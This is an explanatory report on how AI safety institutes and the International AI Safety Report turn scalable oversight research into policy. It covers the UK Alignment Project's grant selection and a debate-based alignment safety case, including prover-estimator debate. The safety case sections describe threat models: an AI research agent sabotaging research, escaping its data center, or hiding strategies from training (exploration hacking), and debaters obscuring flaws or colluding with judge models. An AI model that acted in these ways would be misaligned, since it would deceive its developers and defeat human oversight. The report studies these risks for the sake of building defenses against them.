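# How AI safety institutes and international scientific reports carry oversight research into policy

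## The institutes, the international report, and oversight research

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and carry out or pay for research on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in late 2023. Around the same time, governments meeting at Bletchley Park, in England, agreed on a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which is now the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"). The two institutes and the Report are intermediaries that select, summarize or endorse research for policymakers, but none of them can order an AI company to do anything.

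Some of that research concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. A result in this field usually starts as a paper with a small experiment, which few legislators will read. Whether the result can change what a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has to show an authority depends largely on the bodies that connect researchers with policymakers.

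### Work too long to check

Suppose an AI system produces a hundred-page study of a new training method, with code, forty experiments and a proof, and a human reviewer has two days to judge whether it is sound. She can read the text, rerun two of the experiments and follow the first few pages of the proof, but she cannot tell whether the system left out runs that went badly, or whether a step on page 70 fails in a case that would take her a month to construct.

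Her verdict matters beyond this one study because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used technique, people score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reviewer scores a convincing study as highly as a sound one, the training favors convincing studies. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) identify this reliance on human judgment as the technique's weakness. They suggest that a better way to judge outputs could supply the training signal, so that honesty becomes the model's highest-scoring policy, or could catch false or harmful outputs while the model is in use.

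Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a scalable oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. If a reviewer has to assess a hundred-page study, for example, one system defends the study, another attacks it, and the reviewer decides who won. The attacker only has to point to a flawed step, say on page 70. The defender must then justify that step in pieces small enough for the reviewer to follow, so she ends up ruling on one narrow claim. The case for debate is that a system does better by telling the truth when its opponent can catch and refute a lie. That reasoning fails if the flaw is too diffuse to point to, or if the judge finds the wrong side more persuasive.

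Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how much of its full ability the stronger model shows. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in 2023, with a small model standing in for the human and a large one for the future system. For example, the weak supervisor might answer 60% of test questions correctly, while the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 80% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap. A result near zero would mean that it had learned the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. The hope is that a model trained on a human reviewer's verdicts will learn what she was trying to judge without learning her errors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat scalable oversight as one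 approach to weak-to-strong generalization, in which the weak party provides the reward.

Neither method specifies what a developer should do with a good result, but a safety case might. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim, for instance that a model can do research inside the company without sabotaging it, rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence. In August 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as it is now called, announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence, with a focus on loss of control. The simplest supporting claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that November the institute published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs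 a different claim, such as that training has made the model reliably honest or that its supervisors would notice if it were not. Evidence from debate or weak-to-strong experiments can support claims like these.

### Two institutes and a report

The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Its purpose was largely industrial, to secure national capability in large AI models and spread their use. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the taskforce turned towards safety that June under the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said it wanted the institute because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place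 inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The institute would run its own evaluations, do research, and pass information between companies, governments and academics, possibly as a "trusted intermediary".

Under the same document, the institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. It is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and its evaluations do not certify any system as safe. Its access to the models depended on pledges that companies had made to the Prime Minister.

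On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the founding document, where biased outputs and discrimination are among the first evaluation priorities. The change was smaller for oversight research. In the ministerial statement of 24 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government cited the Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks.

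UK AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and now answers to ministers in the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the transfer in July 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the old department. The move brought the institute closer to the head of government but gave it no legal right to access models. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that UK AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before release, which implied that its access had lapsed. That month, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government did increase the institute's funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard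 against AI risks* reported that that autumn's budget added £120 million.

The American institute also dates from 2023, under President Biden, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and collaborative research. Lutnick presented the change as a retreat from regulation, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found in May 2026 that the core work of evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks had stayed much the same.

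CAISI relies on voluntary measures. SSTI, a US organization that follows science and innovation policy, lists these as guidelines, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers that cover the center's testing. The center also has no statute of its own. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but none had passed by May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. An administration can therefore rename and redirect it at will. It has since been renamed again, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The likely cause is an executive order of late September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.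 The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Researchers behind both oversight methods have held senior posts at these offices. Irving, first author of the debate proposal, was UK AISI's chief scientist by October 2024. Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, became director of CAISI in the spring of 2026 and was removed after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Washington Post*, attributes his removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, a developer then in dispute with the administration. CAISI answers to the President through NIST and the Commerce Secretary, but the episode suggests that the White House can intervene more directly.

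The Report has no legal powers. Countries at Bletchley asked for a "State of the Science" review, and the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. An interim edition followed in May 2024. Under terms the UK government set in 2023, the writers summarize existing research and identify priorities for further research, but do not make policy or regulatory recommendations. UK AISI was to house the secretariat, and ministers expected the institute's own research to inform the text. An oversight finding that appears in both a UK AISI publication and the Report therefore may not have persuaded two independent bodies.

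### Selecting, summarizing and endorsing

An intermediary can do three different things with a piece of research, and people often confuse them. One is to select it, which means deciding that a question deserves money or staff. UK AISI does this through the Alignment Project, the international fund for alignment research that it launched in July 2025, which announced 60 funded projects in February 2026. Funders mostly pay for work on questions that are still open, so a grant for work on debate doesn't show that the funder thinks debate works.

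The Report's task is to summarize what researchers have found and how sure they are. A summary is never wholly neutral, since the writers choose what to include and whether to call it "promising" or "unproven", but it leaves the reader to decide what to do. A body that endorses a method goes further and states that developers should use it, or that an authority should accept its results as evidence. UK AISI came close to this in October 2026, when it published its view of the technical practices that frontier companies most urgently need.

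The confusion has practical consequences. A company could truthfully write that its oversight method appears in an international scientific report and comes from a government-funded project, and a hurried official could take that to mean a public body had approved the method when none had.

### What counts as a working channel

Oversight research needs three links to reach developers through an intermediary. The first is a specific finding that someone can trace into the intermediary's document. An example would be Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' finding that a judge who converses with a single AI adviser seems easier to manipulate than one who only reads the adviser's argument. The general worry that people cannot check AI work does not qualify, because anyone can have it without reading an experiment.

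That document must then be traceable to a regulatory expectation, meaning something an authority expects a developer to do or show, whether in law, a code or official guidance. A citation would establish the link, and shared wording or an account from the people who drafted the rule might too. Finally, the expectation must change what the developer has to show. If a code calls for a description of human oversight, a company can submit a paragraph it has already published. Reporting how often supervisors missed errors that testers had planted in an AI system's work would instead require the company to run a test it could fail.

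A warning from UK AISI's directors reached the Prime Minister in November 2026 but did not become formal policy. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, they wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November, Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office then said that he had asked companies to be transparent, and promised details of new international standards for discussion. His request is not law, code or official guidance, so a company that declines it breaks no rule.

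This test is strict and will miss some real influence. A chief scientist who invented a method can shape a policy in conversation without leaving a written trail. But a looser test, which didn't require a trail, could not distinguish a paper's effect from the many other possible causes of AI oversight policy, including security incidents, lobbying and the mood of a summit. A trail can also suggest influence where there was none, as when officials add a citation to a rule they had already written.

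Tracing the links shows where a finding stopped, and three criteria from research on science advice can help explain why. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that scientific information is likely to influence decisions when the people concerned regard it as credible, relevant to the decision ("salient") and legitimate.

Credibility means that the evidence and the argument are technically sound. A benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gives an idea of the standard so far in research on debate. It measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth, as log p(true) − log p(false), where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system argued for. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the system does better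 by being honest. Earlier experiments tested whether judges answer more accurately after a debate than after hearing one AI system argue for a randomly assigned answer. Sudhir and colleagues object to measuring accuracy because a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model tells her will score well without overseeing it. Debate beat every other method they tried. However, the trial, which they call small and demonstrative, used 100 questions from a set of grade-school mathematics problems and a single judge model, and the "lying" systems were models that the experimenters had told to argue for a wrong answer.

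A larger trial of the same kind would be no more relevant to policy. An official deciding what a company should prove before it lets AI systems run its research needs to know whether supervisors catch serious faults in long technical work, like the reviewer's hundred pages. Trials using school arithmetic, where everyone can look up the answer, provide little evidence of that.

Legitimacy depends on whether those with a stake believe the process was fair and took account of their values and objections. UK AISI tests models that companies voluntarily let it see, and CAISI is officially industry's point of contact, so a skeptic has grounds to ask whose interests shape their advice. Someone who cares chiefly about discrimination may object that UK AISI dropped that subject by ministerial decision. The Report is probably the most legitimate of the three because its panel comes from many countries.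 Cash and colleagues also warned that efforts to strengthen one quality can weaken another, and the Report's terms illustrate this. Governments that disagree about regulation can all sign up to the Report because it makes no recommendations, but an official drafting a code can't use it to find out what to ask of developers.

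## How the UK institute chooses which alignment research to fund

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. The fund pays for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. This field includes scalable oversight. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in credits. Private investors would also put venture capital into companies working on alignment. Ministers justified the fund partly on economic grounds, since they saw distrust of AI as a barrier to its adoption.

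The £15 million was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20 million and compared it with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main backer. ARIA, a British research agency that joined the fund, had a much larger program of its own, worth £59 million. Researchers tend to follow grants, so the institute's rules for choosing projects affect which oversight questions they work on.

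### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short form. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set limits of 500 words for the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. Research sponsors from the institute then judged the forms against five criteria.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* defines five criteria for proposals. A relevant proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's aims. A feasible one can reach its goals in the planned time and budget, and an innovative one goes beyond "incremental improvements to existing work". An actionable one has tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them. The team must also show that it has the expertise and resources to complete the work. According to the institute's *The Alignment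 Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass on all five criteria, so an original idea could not make up for an inexperienced team. When an applicant asked which criterion counted most for the shortlist, the institute replied that it judged the short forms as a whole.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which came from 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At most 7.5% of applications therefore succeeded. Shortlisting eliminated about seven in eight applications, and 59% of the shortlisted teams then won an award.

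Between the two stages, each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks. The sponsor helped with the plan, the budget and the project's theory of change, which explains how its findings would lead to safer AI systems. For a study of debate, the steps might be a proof about what a judge can verify, then an experiment with human judges, then a developer using the method in training. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The institute kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias", since they had reason to want their own teams to succeed.

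That safeguard came only after the sponsors, who were the institute's own researchers, had reviewed the short forms and made the largest cut. They had about 1,200 words per application to go on. The published timetable gave them a week, from 10 to 17 September, and the institute had set it before knowing how many people would apply. The choices may still have been good, but an unusual idea that the sponsors did not recognize as promising would never have reached the independent panel.

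The fund's total rose to £27 million in February 2026, when new backers joined. Dividing that by 60 projects gives an average award of £450,000, well within the range of £50,000 to £1 million that the institute had advertised. In February, the institute described the £27 million as "available" for alignment research, but by August the AI Security Institute's website, *The Alignment Project*, gave over £27 million as the amount "awarded" in the first round. If the institute held some of the money back in February, the average award was smaller. The average was also smaller in cash if the total includes the AWS credits, since subtracting the full £5 million leaves about £367,000 per project. The February announcement gives no figure for any single award, so £450,000 is best read as a rough upper estimate.

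### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund. The first, which researchers call control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to. The second, alignment in the narrower sense, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Scalable oversight serves both goals, because a reviewer who catches sabotage can stop the company from relying on the AI's work, and her scores can make the next model less likely to attempt sabotage.

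The institute arranged the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, because it wanted people from many fields to apply. Oversight questions fit this layout well. A complexity theorist can study what a judge with limited time can verify when two stronger systems argue, while a cognitive scientist can test when human judges side with the wrong system. Both can start without access to a frontier model.

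The agenda covers some subfields in much more detail than others, but the institute warned readers not to take this as a sign of priority. It attributed much of the difference to what its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on. When it first published the agenda, it gave the example of scalable oversight and debate, which accounted for many of the alignment questions. Debate was also Irving's own method. Applicants could propose work on anything that served the two goals, even if the agenda didn't list it. But a convincing 500-word problem statement is easier to write when the funder has already described the problem, so the agenda probably drew more oversight proposals than an evenly detailed one would have.

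### Three of the funded projects

The institute's announcement describes three of the 60 awards and leaves the rest to a separate list. One of the three has scalable oversight as its main aim. The institute picked the three to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they do not show what share of all 60 awards has that aim.

The project that qualifies is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. One component proposes hypotheses and another, the verifier, checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the exchange. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own. Scientist AI would thus rely on a checker with no incentive to lie, rather than on rivalry to expose lies, as debate does. The project also tracks the source and trustworthiness of web data to help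 the model tell fact from opinion.

The difficulty with this design is showing that the written exchange reflects what the system computes. If it does not, a person could follow every line and still miss the real reason for a conclusion.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues come from economics. Their fields, mechanism design and information design, study how rules, incentives and access to information shape the behavior of people with their own aims. Part of the project models how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another part concerns memory, because developers can control what an AI system remembers, while employers can't control what their staff remember. An overseer might give a system the same task twice, with no memory of the first attempt, and hint in only one of the attempts that someone will check the result. If the two answers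 differed, that would be a warning sign. The project could yield oversight methods, but its stated aim is a general framework for balancing capability and safety, so it falls outside the rule.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. An ordinary optimizer behaves somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It settles in a valley where the model makes few errors, but nobody can predict which valley. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, in effect removes the friction. The ball keeps moving with constant total energy, and its path follows a known probability distribution, so the researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in any given region.

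The team will test the method at a larger scale and check whether changing one component of the standard model architecture makes training converge faster. They also want to know whether they can steer training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The project is not oversight research, because nobody in it checks an AI system's work, but supervisors would have less to catch if the project succeeded.

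### What a project has to produce

Funded projects do not have to produce anything a policymaker can use. The institute's website lists policy recommendations under its "actionable" criterion as one option, alongside real-world applications and progress toward safe AI systems. The application guidance leaves policy recommendations out of that criterion and requires only clear outputs in line with the research priorities. Both versions also say that applicants should consider how their work fits the needs of industry or regulators, but a paragraph would probably be enough to show this.

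At a webinar in August 2025, someone asked how the fund would make its outputs practical for regulators and developers, and accessible to the public. The AI Security Institute pointed to its actionability criterion and, according to its written record, offered no specific measures on accessibility. The fund accepts a research paper alone as a deliverable, and it also accepts code or a prototype. Each team must also submit a final report on its findings and their impact, which the fund's staff review to check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes.

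Recipients may not spend the grant on lobbying, a sensible rule for public money, so someone else will usually have to take their results to policymakers. UK AISI is the obvious candidate. Researchers own what they produce but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide license to use it. The institute could therefore use a grantee's experiment in its own guidance or safety cases, though no published rule requires it to.

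This is defensible for basic research. A proof about what a judge can verify may take years to become a test that a company could fail, and requiring policy advice from every mathematician would produce a lot of bad advice. The institute's other terms, however, suit experiments with a clear endpoint better than slow, open-ended theory. It recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it funds them directly, and it usually pays monthly in arrears against milestones.

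### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS back the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total and enough for 12 average awards. The institute's announcement gives no amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic. If the total includes the AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together could account for up to 39% of it.

These companies have a stake in the results. A study showing that developers' supervision methods fail on long technical work would be useful to a regulator but unwelcome to the developers. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside work is still worth funding. It thinks companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while independent teams can pursue conceptual or speculative ideas that fit no company's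 plans. Those ideas would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI chose UK AISI because the institute already had a selection process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

Pooling also has an advantage over direct grants because a common fund can let a public body choose the researchers. A company that pays outside researchers directly chooses them itself, and few companies will seek out their harshest critics.

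How much companies can influence the Alignment Project's awards depends on its rules. OpenAI stated that its money did not influence the selection process, and the timing supports this, since reviewers had already vetted the proposals it helped fund. Anthropic and AWS, however, joined at the launch, under rules that let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The two companies may not have used this rule to favor or block any project, but it gives them a possible way to influence the awards. The institute could prevent this by letting only public and philanthropic funders score applications.

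Funders may also affect what researchers can publish. The AI Security Institute says that publication restrictions depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that recipients should check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Companies that take venture capital may face further limits on sharing sensitive or commercial information. For oversight research, these restrictions could matter more than which projects are funded, because regulators most need to know which methods failed.

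The institute published few rules on conflicts of interest. It barred research sponsors from the final panel and promised to consider conflicts from the first review onward "to ensure fair assessment", but it did not define a conflict or say who else would have to step aside.

LawZero's award shows why more detail would help. Bengio, who also chairs the Report, is one of the expert advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute does not say that the advisers choose projects, so he may have had no part in the award. Its announcement identifies him as LawZero's founder but does not mention his position with the fund or whether he stood aside. Other advisers have ties to developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and the fund's website lists Sydney Levine as a visiting scientist at Google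 DeepMind. In a field this small, a board without such ties would be hard to assemble and might know less. The institute could still easily publish its advisers' interests and a record of who stood aside from which decision.

Capacity, a trade publication, reported a different worry, that the fund relies too heavily on international technology companies. It quoted Mark Boost, the chief executive of Civo, a British cloud provider. Boost is not a neutral critic, because Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, but the dependence is real. OpenAI alone supplied nearly half of the £12 million added to the fund in February 2026, and the fund can shrink if its backers lose interest.

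### The second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute and its parent department promised that a second round would open that summer, and the plan also appeared on the fund's website in March. By August, according to the site, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer further academic grants.

The notice gave no reason, so the two explanations here are guesses, and both could be true. The fund may have lacked money, since a second round would have needed new contributions if the first used up the whole £27 million. It may also have lacked expert time, because research sponsors review applications, coach the shortlisted teams and typically hold monthly calls with each funded project, and the institute was losing people. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research,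 and researchers from the institute's alignment team have helped to set up a nonprofit called Resolution.

The August notice links to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which in May 2026 listed no successor. The page listed the Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. The fund concentrates on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, but it accepts other topics in safe AI development, so a researcher planning a small debate experiment could apply. The institute's other program, the Systemic Safety Grants, had closed to applications after the institute selected 20 projects. In the autumn, after the notice, the government added £120 million to the institute's funding, and this money could pay for a larger successor.

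Results from the first round will arrive gradually. On the recommended timetable, a project that began in February 2026 would end between August 2026 and February 2028, though the shorter projects that the institute funds directly could have finished by August 2026. The fund's home page that August gave the size of the round but no findings. Final reports go to the fund's staff, and the application rules do not commit the fund to publishing them, so outsiders may have to rely on the researchers' own papers to learn which projects worked.

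## How the UK institute turned debate research into a safety case

In May 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Irving and a fourth colleague at UK AISI wrote out the argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of a system it had trained by debate. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), is laid out like a real safety case and lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undo the argument. They call it a sketch because the details are hypothetical and much of the evidence does not exist. Earlier sketches argued that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its developer could contain it. They describe theirs as the first detailed sketch to argue that a model is trustworthy, and the first to rest mainly on theory about training instead of test results.

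### The system and the harm

The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, somewhat better than people do. The company runs two copies. One, the "oracle", answers staff questions and suggests experiments but cannot run code, and the company logs its conversations. The other works in a data center with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours, work that would take people a week or two. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data center. Questions that depend on value judgments are out of scope.

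The main harm is research sabotage. The agent might fake data, set up a misleading experiment, or put a false claim or faulty code into its paper. If the paper is about how to align the next model, the company could build that model on a false result. The agent might also escape from the data center or hide malicious code in files that leave it. Buhl and colleagues name these two dangers but do not give the arguments against them. The oracle needs its own safety case because it could persuade or blackmail staff, and the developer must also show that the two copies cannot secretly coordinate. A finished version of the sketch would therefore cover only one kind of harm from one of the two copies.

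The developer has to defend four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. "Honest" here means only that the agent outputs correct answers.

### Learning to play the debate game

An agent is good at the game if training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could score noticeably better by changing its strategy. A developer would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can play this way, and training records showing that scores have stopped rising. The developer would also have to show that scores stopped rising because the debaters had no better strategies left to find.

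That last part is hard because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might hide a strong counterargument by never using it, and its scores would level off just as an honest debater's do. Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze the main debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, the debater was probably already arguing as well as it could.

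In 2025 nobody knew how to get a robust guarantee of this kind, a gap that Buhl and colleagues call major. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training can go wrong, but they describe this assumption as "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box empty.

Newer theory has made the claim look harder to defend. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work mostly analyzed debaters who already know how the judge decides. Real models have to learn this from verdicts, and training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They constructed cases in which debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are mathematical constructions, so they don't show that debate training fails for language models. But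 they do mean that even if honesty is a winning strategy, a developer needs separate evidence that its model learned to play honestly.

### Obfuscated arguments

The next claim is that an agent that plays the debate game well gives correct answers. The developer cannot check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to rule on every branch. That procedure would be too large to run, but a debate follows only one path through the tree of arguments. As in Go, a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though the players try only a few of them. The developer must show that the debate gives nearly the same answer as the full procedure, and that the full procedure gives true answers.

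Debate fails if a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime. The dishonest one claims that it is, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. To win, the honest debater has to name an interval that does contain one. That requires factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so the honest debater loses even though both know the argument contains a lie.

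An earlier protocol avoids the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

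### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, a month after the sketch, keeps the shortcut of following a single path. The prover answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgment settles it in the last round. The prover scores in a round only if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, and it scores more when the error is bigger.

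This leaves the prover almost no reward for hiding a flaw that it cannot locate itself. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only guess, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

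The guarantee requires that training can produce a model that correctly answers the question and every subclaim, and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong.

For example, suppose the claim is that most published studies support a certain drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies, or one sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. Errors that affect each favorable study with probability 1/4 can therefore flip the result every time, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favorable, a single error is enough and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100.

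Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The developer can make ε smaller, but the conditions then become stricter, because each may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the prover will be right more than 95% of the time if each condition fails on no more than one question in 25,600. Training must also come so close to equilibrium that neither debater could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy, on a scale where honest play earns the prover at least 0.004. Showing that the debaters have learned the game therefore takes much more than showing that their scores have leveled off.

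The estimator may also need a lot of computation. In this example, the proof's upper limit on that computation includes the factor 25,600 squared, about 655 million, and each extra subclaim per round multiplies the limit by roughly eight. A trained estimator might need far less, but experiments would have to show that.

The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. The developer loses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". They suggest that many scientific questions are stable because they rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, but that mathematical proofs are not and might go to a computer proof checker instead. Nobody knows how much AI research is stable, and Buhl and colleagues left that evidence box empty too.

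Under the theorem, the prover's average score falls below a known threshold if the debaters cannot produce arguments that meet the conditions. An official could therefore ask a developer to report that score as a sign of whether training had worked.

However, an official who acted on an earlier preprint would have relied on a faulty proof. The preprint's main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

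### A stronger protocol and its limit

In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they could guarantee correct answers only on average, and they believed this was unavoidable in their setting. By October, four of the same researchers had a protocol that does better. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure.

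In the drug example, if the prover says that two thirds of the studies are favorable but the majority does not support the drug, at least a sixth of all the studies must be falsely labeled as favorable. If the opponent picks at random from the two thirds, it finds a false one with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. In a debate three levels deep, with ρ = 4 at each level, the chance of finding a false claim is at least 1/64, and about 300 debates raise it to 99%. Checking every branch of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each level would take almost a million judgments.

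The new guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues say this kind of equilibrium is much easier to reach in training than the one in prover-estimator debate. That would help support the claim about learning the game, but it doesn't show that a model has tried all its strategies.

Li and colleagues also proved that the number of queries cannot fall much further if a protocol treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers to its questions. Any such protocol needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as ρ^d. All earlier theory on debate treats judgment this way. A method that needs fewer queries for unstable questions would therefore have to use some knowledge of how people judge, which has to be studied through experiments with people.

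### The judges

All of these guarantees assume that the judge at the end of the debate is right. Buhl and colleagues expect showing this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They would test the judges with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the organizers know the answers. Judges who do well there may still do worse in other subjects. To save human time, a model would imitate the judges during training, and the developer would have to show that this model imitates them accurately and does not collude with the agent.

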